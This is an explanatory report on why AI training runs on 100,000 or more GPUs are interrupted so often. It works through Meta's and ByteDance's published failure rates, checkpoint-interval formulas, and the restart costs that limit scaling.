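# Hardware failures and engineering instability in AI training runs on 100,000 or more accelerators

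## What is a giant training run, and why can one fault stop it?

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. The largest runs use 100,000 or more accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The chips all work on the same model at once, usually for weeks or months. In most runs they work in step, so a fault in one chip can stop all the others. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes.

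Clusters reached this size only recently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The group measures size in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would supply the same computing power. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, and Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, held it in late May 2026 with about 760,000. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several connected buildings, and a plan for roughly one million working in lockstep.

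The largest AI data center by power capacity in November 2026 was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, and it expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A training run may also use only part of a site, because an owner can divide one data center among many jobs.

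### One training step

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, which the company trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The weights start random, and training improves them through a long series of small corrections, called steps.

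Each step begins with a batch of text from the training data. Software splits the batch among replicas, which are groups of accelerators that each hold one full copy of the model. The accelerators run the text forward through the network and compare the predicted probabilities with the tokens that came next. They use this comparison to compute the loss, a number that is low when the model gave the right tokens a high probability. The accelerators then work backward through the network to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss.

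Because the replicas processed different text, they now hold different gradients. An operation called all-reduce adds these up and gives every replica the total. The optimizer, the rule that converts a gradient into a change of weights, then makes the same update on every replica, and the next step can start. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step on Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds.

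Their all-reduce passes numbers around a ring. With N replicas, each GPU cuts its gradient into N portions and sends one to its right-hand neighbor, which adds its own values and sends the sum on. After N − 1 passes, every GPU holds the finished total for one portion. Another N − 1 passes carry the finished portions around until every GPU has all of them, so 16 replicas need 30 passes. Each GPU exchanges data with only two neighbors, which reduces the load on the network but also means that the sum cannot finish if any GPU in the ring stops responding.

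Splitting the batch among replicas is called data parallelism. The largest models need far more memory than one chip has, so engineers also split the model itself. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer, each holding a slice of the layer's weights. They have to combine partial results inside every layer, many times per step, so they need very fast links. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a different set of consecutive layers. The batch moves through the groups in small pieces, with one group working on a new piece while the next group handles the previous one. Some chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

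Large runs combine these methods. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance for systems of more than 100,000 GPUs, uses the standard description of such a run as N replicas of M GPUs each, or N × M GPUs in all. Meta's engineers settled on 10 to 20 replicas, or about 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs per replica in a run of 98,000. In Meta's network, a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack, so the engineers keep each replica inside one building and send only the gradient sums between buildings. Google similarly split its Gemini Ultra model within blocks of 4,096 TPUs and used data parallelism between them, according to its paper *Gemini* (2023).

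### Why every chip is a single point of failure

Training is synchronous when every accelerator must finish a step before any can start the next. Engineers accept this rule because it keeps all copies of the model identical. The cluster then computes what one enormous computer would, and no copy trains on out-of-date weights.

When a chip fails, its replica loses a slice of a layer that no other chip in the replica holds, so the replica cannot finish its calculation or contribute a gradient. The all-reduce cannot finish without that gradient, so every other replica is idle even though it still works. Replacing the failed chip is not enough to resume training, because standard communication software needs a complete list of members when it starts up. All the other chips must therefore rebuild their connections when the new one joins.

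Sometimes a fault stops a run without producing a clear error. Reflection AI found that failed network cards made its jobs hang instead of crash, because a bug in Nvidia's communication library kept the error from reaching the training program. The jobs stayed hung until a timer killed them.

Size makes this worse because faults become more frequent as accelerators are added. Suppose that each accelerator has a fault once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A single accelerator will almost certainly get through the next hour, but a cluster of 100,000 will have a fault every half hour on average. If the faults are independent, the cluster's chance of an hour without one is e^(−2), or about one in seven. Google states that, in general, the time between hardware failures shrinks in proportion to the number of accelerators.

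Runs of different sizes can be compared by their GPU-hours per interruption, which is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours run, divided by the number of interruptions. An interruption is any event that stops a run and sends it back to a saved state, whether or not hardware broke. Lee and colleagues give a figure of about 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption for the runs that produced Meta's Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes.

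A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's records. In pre-training, the main stage in which a model is trained on general text, Reflection AI's checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes each, or about 15 bytes per parameter, several times what the weights alone usually need. The company saved one every 250 steps. Meta's system writes one to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at its usual pace. When a synchronous run stops, it goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats everything since. If failures happen at random times, each one loses half a checkpoint interval of work on average, plus the time the restart takes.

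### Measuring what a run gets done

Engineers measure these losses using goodput, the share of scheduled time in which a run makes lasting progress. Some call it effective training time. Companies count different things when they calculate it, so comparing their percentages can be very misleading.

For Gemini, Google defined goodput as the time spent computing "useful new steps" divided by the job's elapsed time. By that measure, its largest job improved from 85% to 97%. Reflection AI counts only time spent on steps that stayed in the final model's history. If engineers discard a stretch of training and go back to an earlier checkpoint, none of that time counts, even if every chip worked perfectly. Reflection AI's goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% after a series of fixes.

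*Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) uses the share of total time in which a job consumes new training data:

effective training time = 1 − (startup time + number of failures × time to recover) / total time

Recovery time, as defined here, includes repeating steps the job had completed before the failure. Salpekar and colleagues leave out those repeated steps in their best-known figure. They take the 18 minutes between failures at 100,000 GPUs, subtract a 10-minute restart, and get 8/18, or 44%. The same synchronous run would score lower under the definition used here.

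Goodput can also be defined more broadly. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) measures it across Google's whole fleet of TPUs as the product of three fractions. The first is the share of the fleet's time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. The second is the share of that time that produces progress saved in a checkpoint. The third is the program's ideal running time divided by its actual running time. A job could score very well under the Gemini definition but only moderately under this one because its code was slow.

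That last fraction is similar to another measure, model FLOP utilization, or MFU. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.) MFU is the rate at which a run does the arithmetic the model requires, divided by the chips' theoretical maximum rate. It is well below 100% even when nothing is broken, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for each other. Reflection AI reports an MFU of 21% in steady running and 18% with restarts included.

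Goodput and MFU answer different questions, and a run needs both to be high. If MFU comes from steady running alone, the compute that ends up in the model is roughly:

effective compute = number of accelerators × peak speed × scheduled time × MFU × goodput

Wongpanich and colleagues stress that a busy accelerator does not guarantee that training is progressing. An accelerator that repeats lost steps is just as busy as one doing new work.

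### Loss, scaling laws and the "wall"

Developers pay for giant runs because loss has fallen in a regular way as compute has grown. The usual formula is

L(C) = E + k·C^(−a)

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and k and a are positive constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Language is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model could not always know the next word. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), following earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, identifies E with the entropy of natural text, a measure of that unpredictability. It also gives a fuller version of the law with one term for the number of parameters and another for the amount of data. The short version in C therefore assumes that the developer balanced the two sensibly.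 A model with too little data for its size can land above the curve for that reason alone.

OpenAI used such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted the curve to smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of the run's partial results, and measured the loss on a body of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

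The formula implies diminishing returns. If a = 0.1, for example, and the removable part of the loss, k·C^(−a), is now 1.00, then ten times the compute reduces it to 0.79, a hundred times to 0.63, and a thousand times to 0.50. Each tenfold increase takes far more compute than the one before and reduces the loss by less, and the curve is nearly flat close to E.

A scaling wall means that runs beyond some level of compute keep landing above the curve that smaller runs predicted, as if *a* had shrunk or *E* were higher than anyone had thought. A flattening curve alone doesn't establish this. The short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* makes the same distinction, saying that returns have always diminished and that results worse than the known power laws predict would be new.

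In public debate, people use the word "wall" more loosely, including when a new model seems hardly better than the last one or not worth its price. Either can happen while the loss follows the curve exactly, because the formula predicts how well a model guesses text, not how useful buyers will find it. Late in 2024, reporters wrote that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025, which seemed to support those reports.

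OpenAI applies the scaling law to "properly-trained" models, and nobody can take proper training for granted on 100,000 accelerators. Interruptions may have wasted some of the compute, making the true C smaller than the developer's bill suggests. That alone should do modest harm. With a = 0.1, losing a fifth of the compute raises the removable loss by only about 2%. A faulty chip that corrupted the weights, or instability from which the run never fully recovered, could do much more harm, and from outside the result might look just like a bend in the scaling curve. When a giant run disappoints, it may therefore be unclear whether the developer has learned something about scaling or only about that run.

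## How often do giant runs break, and what breaks?

Meta has published interruption rates for several of its training clusters, and most are between about 30,000 and 85,000 GPU-hours per interruption. At those rates, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 to 50 minutes. The range is wide partly because some machines are more reliable than others, and partly because engineers do not always count the same events.

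### Converting the published figures

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. During 54 days of pre-training, its engineers recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected. The engineers had planned the other 47 to upgrade firmware (a device's built-in low-level software) or to change the run's settings or data.

GPU-hours = 16,384 × 54 × 24 ≈ 21.2 million

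GPU-hours per unexpected interruption = 21.2 million / 419 ≈ 50,700

GPU-hours per interruption of any kind = 21.2 million / 466 ≈ 45,600

Meta's training run on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted about every 2.78 hours, counting all 466 interruptions over 54 days, including planned ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or roughly one every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta for the 2.78-hour figure but describes it as the interval between hardware failures.

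Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, then 1,000 servers supply 192,000 GPU-hours a day, or about 83,500 per interruption. Meta engineers also studied the company's research clusters, one of which has 16,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. They fitted a model to past failures and projected 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours at 131,072, which are both about 30,000 GPU-hours per failure.

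For Meta's Prometheus cluster, Lee and colleagues report that firmware fixes and other changes have raised the figure from 47,000 GPU-hours in the Muse Wonder runs to more than 54,000. The cluster was far less reliable at first, with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, but a year later it had about 11 a day, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on The Register and Meta.

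In an example published by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, Wan and colleagues show a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days, or one restart per 8,600 GPU-hours.

| Run or cluster | Published figure | GPU-hours per interruption | Gap at the same rate on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, unexpected only | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B, all | 466 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 45,600 | 27 minutes |
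| Meta research clusters, projected | 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs; 0.23 hours at 131,072 | about 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Meta job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, figure for 100,000 GPUs | one every 18 minutes | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Prometheus, at first | 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs | 192 | 7 seconds |
| Prometheus, a year later | 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs | 17,500 | 10 minutes |
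| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | 47,000 GPU-hours | 47,000 | 28 minutes |
| Prometheus, after further fixes | over 54,000 GPU-hours | 54,000 | 32 minutes |
| ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs | 28 runs in ten days | 8,600 | 5 minutes |

The last column assumes that a larger cluster has the same rate per GPU, which may be wrong. The ByteDance row looks bad mainly because it counts breakdowns and also the times engineers stopped the job, which they did repeatedly, to change the training method. Nearly everything else in the table comes from Meta. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have published much less about interruptions, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether Meta's rates are typical.

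Rules of thumb can give lower failure rates than those recorded in actual runs. Hoffman and Smith (2026) warn in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". If 0.01% is the chance that a GPU fails on a given day, 10,000 GPUs will average one failure a day, or one per 240,000 GPU-hours. At the rate of the Muse Wonder runs, 10,000 GPUs would have about five interruptions a day.

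GPU servers also seem to break much more often than the machines in older supercomputers. In 2018, a team from Sandia National Laboratories ran one simulation for three days on more than 19,000 servers without GPUs and had six hardware failures. If the simulation ran the whole time, that is one failure per 229,000 server-hours, while the Llama 3 run had a hardware problem about every 8,100. Six failures are a very small sample, but the gap is large enough that GPU servers probably do break more often.

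### Why one failure every 18 minutes?

Two figures in the table come from the same paper but are inconsistent. If the failure rate per GPU in Meta's 32,000-GPU job held at 100,000 GPUs, the larger run would stop every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues instead use 18 minutes, which implies a failure rate per GPU almost three times as high. Their figure of 44% for effective training time would rise to 80% with 50 minutes between failures and the same ten-minute restart.

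The paper is inconsistent about the source of the 18-minute figure. The introduction presents it as an estimate from the team's studies, a later section attributes it to production data, and the calculation of effective training time assumes it. The team ran its full-scale test, on 98,000 GPUs, only once and for a short time, and killed a replica on purpose to see how the system would recover, so that test could not have supplied the figure.

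The number may come from the older research clusters. At 100,000 GPUs, the model fitted to those clusters also gives 18 minutes:

0.23 hours × 131,072 / 100,000 ≈ 0.30 hours

Salpekar and colleagues do not connect the two, and the match could be a coincidence. If they did use that model, the 18-minute figure is based on A100 machines running many different research jobs. But the 32,000-GPU job ran on a cluster from which engineers had already removed many unreliable GPUs.

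There are also good reasons to expect a 100,000-GPU cluster to do worse per GPU than one a third of its size. Meta's test spanned four buildings, so the gradient sums had to pass through more switches and much longer links. Some software bugs also appear only at full scale. Meta's engineers built a tool that emulates a very large run on ordinary processors, and used it to find and fix many bugs before the GPUs were available. The tool would not have exposed bugs in code that runs on the GPUs themselves.

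The Prometheus figures of 47,000 and 54,000 GPU-hours fall between the two estimates. They are probably the best public guide to a new run because they come from recent training on current hardware. On 100,000 GPUs, they imply an interruption about every half hour. An interruption every 18 minutes seems too pessimistic for a cluster that engineers have had time to repair, but it could easily be right for one that has just opened.

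### What breaks

Meta has published the causes of unexpected interruptions for both the Llama 3 run and the 32,000-GPU job. The table below lists the counts and the rates per million GPU-hours. The rates for the 32,000-GPU job assume that the average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day covers all 678 listed interruptions, which implies about 57 million GPU-hours, or ten to eleven weeks of training.

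| Cause | Llama 3 405B: count | Per million GPU-hours | 32,000-GPU job: count | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (later "faulty GPU compute") | 148 | 7.0 | 50 | 0.9 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 3.4 | 155 | 2.7 |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 0.8 | not listed | |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 0.3 | 1 | under 0.1 |
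| Silent data corruption (later also invalid numbers) | 6 | 0.3 | 37 | 0.7 |
| PCIe device | not listed | | 122 | 2.2 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 1.6 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Network card | 7 | 0.3 | not listed | |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Other server parts and cooling | 11 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 1.5 | 42 | 0.7 |
| Software bug or dependency | 56 | 2.6 | 48 | 0.8 |
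| Kernel fault or system reboot | not listed | | 77 | 1.4 |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 0.3 | 61 | 1.1 |
| Unknown | not listed | | 7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 419 | 19.7 | 678 | 12.0 |

Faulty GPUs account for 148 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, or 35.3%. Meta's table gives 30.1%, which looks like an error. Meta's total of 58.7% for all GPU problems includes the same error. The counts add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%.

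In the later job, high-bandwidth memory became the leading cause of interruptions, and faulty GPUs fell to fourth place. This memory is made of stacked chips mounted right next to the processor and holds the weights and intermediate results. Its share of interruptions rose from 17% to 23%, even though it caused about a fifth fewer interruptions per GPU-hour than before. It moved up the list because interruptions from faulty GPUs fell much faster.

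Salpekar and colleagues credit that decline to work on specific kinds of failure and to the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Some of the decline may be relabeling, because the later list has a large new category for devices on PCIe, the standard connection between parts inside a server, which includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors. But even if every PCIe fault were a faulty GPU, the combined rate would be 3.0 per million GPU-hours, less than half the earlier 7.0.

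The PCIe category also includes solid-state drives that a serious firmware bug switched into read-only mode. With this kind of fault, machines don't fail independently, because every drive with the same firmware has the same bug. A cluster can go from almost no drive failures to a steady stream of them, and an update can then fix all the drives together.

Meta classes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions in each run as hardware-related, but the boundary is uncertain. In the 32,000-GPU job, the explicitly hardware categories add up to only 72%, even counting host maintenance and corrupted numbers. The other roughly 6 percentage points must come from kernel faults (errors in the core of a server's operating system), reboots or timeouts, any of which could have a software cause. A communication timeout, for example, shows only that some GPUs waited too long for the others. These timeouts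 made up 2% of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run and 9% in the later one.

ByteDance's records look very different. Wan and colleagues list 55,365 incidents over three months, from 778,135 language-model jobs:

- CUDA errors, meaning errors from Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, made up 36.1%.
- Engineers stopped jobs to change code or data in 17.3% of cases.
- Overloaded processors accounted for 11.0%, and servers that ran out of ordinary memory for 10.1%.
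- Jobs that hung without an error message made up 9.9%.
- GPU memory errors were only 0.3%, and disk faults 0.1%.

ByteDance's list sorts incidents by symptom, and a CUDA error can come from a broken chip or from a bug in the training program, so the list doesn't show that the company's GPUs have unusually reliable memory. Most of the 778,135 jobs must also have been small. A job that fills up a server's memory often has a simple configuration mistake, which engineers would normally catch before starting a run on thousands of GPUs.

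For jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced three symptoms to their causes over one month. Infrastructure (the underlying hardware and system software) caused 21 of 26 hangs and three of four cases of invalid numbers. But the engineers' own code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Across all three symptoms, code caused 47 incidents and infrastructure 45. Because these symptoms are ambiguous, the nearly even split may not hold for interruptions in general, but it suggests that Meta's 78% should not be assumed to hold for every company.

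Code causes so much trouble because engineers keep changing it during a run. They speed it up, adjust the data mix and add features for later stages of training. When a job fails just after a change, they may not know whether the cause was the new code or a machine that happened to break at the same time.

The same confusion arises with firmware. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release*, describes an update that halted automatically because too many servers had rebooted uncleanly. A hardware hang that the engineers already knew about had left those servers stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the reboot only exposed it. An interruption log that listed the firmware update as the cause would have been wrong.

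### Why new clusters break so often

Complicated hardware often fails most when it is new. Weak parts give out early, some cables are badly connected, and the firmware still has undiscovered bugs. As engineers fix these problems, the failure rate falls and steadies, and it rises again only when parts start to wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after the shape of the graph.

Prometheus is an extreme case. Taken literally, 1,000 interruptions a day would stop an 8,000-GPU job every 86 seconds, which is barely enough time for a few training steps and much less than a restart usually takes. No large synchronous run could make progress at that rate. The figure makes more sense if engineers measured the rate on smaller jobs and scaled it up. At the same rate per GPU, a 72-GPU job would stop every 2.7 hours.

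In Meta's H100 servers, eight GPUs share NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection between chips. The Prometheus cluster uses a newer Nvidia design that connects 72 GPUs this way, normally in one rack. Lee and colleagues say that one of Meta's versions splits the 72 GPUs between two racks of 36 that still work as one unit.

The larger a group of GPUs, the less likely it is that all of them are working. If 0.5% of GPUs are out of service at any time, the probability that every GPU works is 96% (0.995^8) in a group of eight and 70% (0.995^72) in a group of 72. If the software needs a complete group, one bad GPU now makes 71 good ones unusable, up from seven in a group of eight. Meta therefore runs only 64 of the 72 and keeps the rest as spares.

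ServerNews reports that the cluster has more than 600,000 connections, and that even a slight loss of signal quality causes frequent recovery cycles on NVLink connections. If each connection failed once in ten years, one would fail about every nine minutes. Meta now monitors the signals continuously and stress-tests the equipment before it enters service, so that weak connections fail before a training run depends on them.

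Meta had already faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2022, when it began training large language models. It increased the size of its jobs from 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks, and the jobs started failing too often to make good progress. Meta (2025) says that it then worked with its partners to reduce the normalized interruption rate about 50-fold. By comparison, the drop from 1,000 to 11 on Prometheus is about 90-fold.

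In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. If those faults had occurred at random across the roughly 4,000 servers, they would probably have hit 37 different ones. Finding and removing a few bad servers can therefore lower the interruption rate far more than their number would suggest.

The reported 11 interruptions a day does not fit Meta's figures. 8,000 GPUs supply 192,000 GPU-hours a day, so one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours means about four a day, and one every 54,000 means about three and a half. Confusion over units is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the targets in the same trade report are consistent with each other. Two interruptions a day would be one every 96,000 GPU-hours, close to the stated goal of 100,000. Counting the spare GPUs differently would change the result by only about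 a tenth.

The two figures more likely describe different things. The 11 may cover every job on the cluster, including jobs on recently installed racks, and may also come from an earlier date. The 47,000 covers only the Muse Wonder runs. Lee and colleagues' numbers are better for judging large training runs because they come directly from Meta and refer to specific runs.

Even those numbers are worse than the 83,500 GPU-hours of the 32,000-GPU job on older H100s. They are close to what Meta got from H100s in the Llama 3 run, so each new generation of hardware seems to lose some of the reliability that engineers had achieved with the last. But each new chip can do roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so Prometheus probably gets more training done between interruptions than the older cluster did.

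Clusters are growing faster than these rates are improving. At 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a synchronous run on the million GPUs that Meta plans for Prometheus would stop about every three minutes. Reaching the goal of 100,000 GPU-hours would only extend that to six minutes.

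## How much training time do interruptions cost as runs grow?

If each restart takes ten minutes, a synchronous run loses about 7% of its time to interruptions on 16,384 GPUs and about a third on 100,000. Most of the increase comes from the restarts. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost steps still take fairly little time, because engineers can save more often when failures become more frequent.

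### The checkpoint formula

The cost depends on four times: *c*, the pause needed to save a checkpoint; *t*, the training time between checkpoints; *M*, the mean time between failures; and *R*, the time from a failure until training resumes. The share of time lost is roughly

c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The term c/t is the fraction of time the run spends saving. A run that pauses for five seconds every ten minutes loses 0.8% of its time this way. The term t/(2M) is the fraction spent repeating work, since a failure occurs once every M and destroys half an interval of work on average. Each failure also requires a restart that takes R, which adds R/M.

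Saving more often raises c/t and lowers t/(2M). Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

t = √(2cM)

With this interval, the total loss is √(2c/M) + R/M. J. W. Young published the formula for the interval in 1974, and *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (Cappello, Casanova and Robert, 2009) gave the version with restart time. The restart time R does not affect the best interval, because the run has to restart after every failure however often it saves.

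Restart losses grow faster than checkpoint losses as a cluster gets larger. M is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, so a cluster six times larger has six times the restart losses but about 2.5 times the checkpoint losses. This assumes restarts take no longer on the larger cluster, which is optimistic.

### From 16,384 GPUs to 100,000

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024) estimates *c*, the time to save a checkpoint, for Llama 3 405B. A checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the 405 billion parameters, or 4.86 terabytes in total. Meta's storage could write two terabytes a second, so a save takes about 2.5 seconds.

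At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which is close to the rate of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, a run on 16,384 GPUs has a failure about every three hours. The best interval between checkpoints is then about four minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work take up 2.1% of the time. On 100,000 GPUs, the average time between failures is 30 minutes, the best interval is 95 seconds, and checkpoints and repeated work take up 5.3% of the time.

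Ten-minute restarts add 5.5 percentage points to the share of training time lost to interruptions at 16,384 GPUs and 33 points at 100,000 GPUs, bringing the total for the larger run to 39%.

The 2.5-second figure assumes that storage runs at its full rated speed, which may be too optimistic. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that checkpoint writes on a 504-GPU cluster averaged only 16% of the storage system's maximum speed. At 16%, saving the Llama model would take about 15 seconds, and checkpoint losses on 100,000 GPUs would rise from 5% to 13%.

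Saves can be much slower than that. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) assumed five minutes per save for jobs on Meta's older research clusters. It calculated that a job on 12,000 GPUs could reach 90% effective training time only if saves took about ten seconds or failures happened about one-sixth as often. One remedy is to write checkpoints in the background, so that *c* covers only the short pause in training.

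Slow restarts matter much less on a small cluster. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or about one every three days. Its automatic retries had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, so at that failure rate downtime takes up only 2% to 3% of the time. On 100,000 GPUs, three or four more failures would normally happen during a 1.9-hour restart.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula works only when M is much longer than *c*, *t* and R. On 300,000 GPUs, with one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, M is ten minutes, the same as the restart time. The formula then gives a loss of 109%, which is impossible. Cappello and colleagues took results above 100% to mean that the job no longer makes progress.

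That reading is too pessimistic, because the formula counts a full restart for every failure, even one that happens during an earlier restart. If a second failure comes four minutes into a ten-minute restart, the restart has to begin again and the run loses 14 minutes in total, but the formula counts 20.

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) gives an exact formula for the time lost when failures are random and independent, along with the simpler approximations. The run is training at a given moment only if no failure has happened in the last R minutes, which has probability e^(−R/M). When *c* and *t* are very small, the useful share of time is close to this probability, so it is about 37% when M equals R.

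Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping *c*, *t* and R each below 0.27M, so that two failures rarely fall within the same interval. With a ten-minute restart, M must then be at least 37 minutes, which restricts the simple formula to clusters of up to about 81,000 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 is slightly outside this range, and the simple formula overstates its loss as 39%, compared with 32% from the exact formula.

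The table uses a 2.5-second save, a ten-minute restart and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The last column multiplies the number of GPUs by the exact useful share.

| GPUs | Mean time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Loss, simple formula | Loss, exact formula | Equivalent GPUs without interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.9 minutes | 8% | 7% | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 95 seconds | 39% | 32% | 68,000 |
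| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 55 seconds | 109% | 66% | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 350% | 97% | 30,000 |

### Epoch AI's argument that failures will not limit scaling

Epoch AI reached a much more optimistic conclusion from the same formula without the R/M term. It calculated how large a cluster would have to be for M to shrink to *c*, so that a failure would come, on average, in the time it takes to save one checkpoint. For the Llama model and its 2.5-second saves, the answer is

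50,000 hours / 2.5 seconds ≈ 70 million GPUs

Saving to other GPUs' memory would be faster than saving to storage. Each GPU in the Llama run had about four gigabytes of state to save. If each one sent copies to four other GPUs over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link, the save would take 0.32 seconds, which would raise the ceiling to about 560 million GPUs.

Both figures are for a model with 405 billion parameters, but a developer with that many GPUs would train a larger one. Epoch AI therefore repeated the calculation with the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, under which the best model size grows with the square root of compute. Checkpoints then grow more slowly than the cluster. The ceiling becomes 94 billion GPUs if the network's total capacity grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, and far more if it grows in proportion to that number. Epoch AI concluded that hardware failures set no practical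 limit on the size of a run.

Epoch AI assumes that the failure rate per GPU stays the same and that working spares are always ready. The spares would be affordable, because a million-GPU cluster with about 20 failures an hour would need 480 spare servers, or about 0.4% of the cluster, if each repair took a day. Epoch AI also assumes that a failure rarely destroys all the copies of a GPU's state at once. Keeping copies in different racks would help with a local power cut, but recovery from a fire or an earthquake would still require a checkpoint in remote storage.

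The more serious problem is that Epoch AI leaves restart time out of its formula and both ceilings. It lists recovery as part of the time lost to a failure, and in a note it estimates that loading the Llama checkpoint would take about five minutes, because 128 groups of GPUs would each read the whole checkpoint from storage. If R is five minutes, M equals R at about 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of the 70 million.

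Epoch AI has a reason to concentrate on saving. With copies in GPU memory, a replacement GPU needs to read from only one other GPU, so loading should be faster than saving. That would remove most of the five minutes, but not the time needed to detect the failure, restart the software and reconnect the GPUs. At 560 million GPUs, all of this would have to fit into about a third of a second.

Even with instant restarts, the 70-million ceiling would be hard to reach. At that size, the mean time between failures would be 2.5 seconds, while a normal step on Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds. The chance of completing such a step without a failure would be e^(−8), or about one in 3,000. The ceilings are better understood as limits that account only for the time spent on checkpoints.

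### What takes ten minutes at 98,000 GPUs

Meta has measured what Epoch AI left out. Salpekar and colleagues timed the parts of a synchronous restart on clusters of different sizes and found that the total reached as much as ten minutes at about 100,000 GPUs:

- **Replacing the failed GPU** took up to five minutes when the job gave back all its GPUs and requested a new set. Keeping a few standby GPUs ready made this much faster.
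- **Reconnecting the GPUs** took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000.
- **Starting the software, loading the checkpoint and checking the machines** took about the same time at every size.
- **The first training step** took several minutes, because the program had to compile code and load its first batches of data.

Some of these times vary a lot from one restart to the next, and Meta could not repeat the largest tests. But reconnecting took nearly 12 times as long with six times as many GPUs, an increase too large to be noise.

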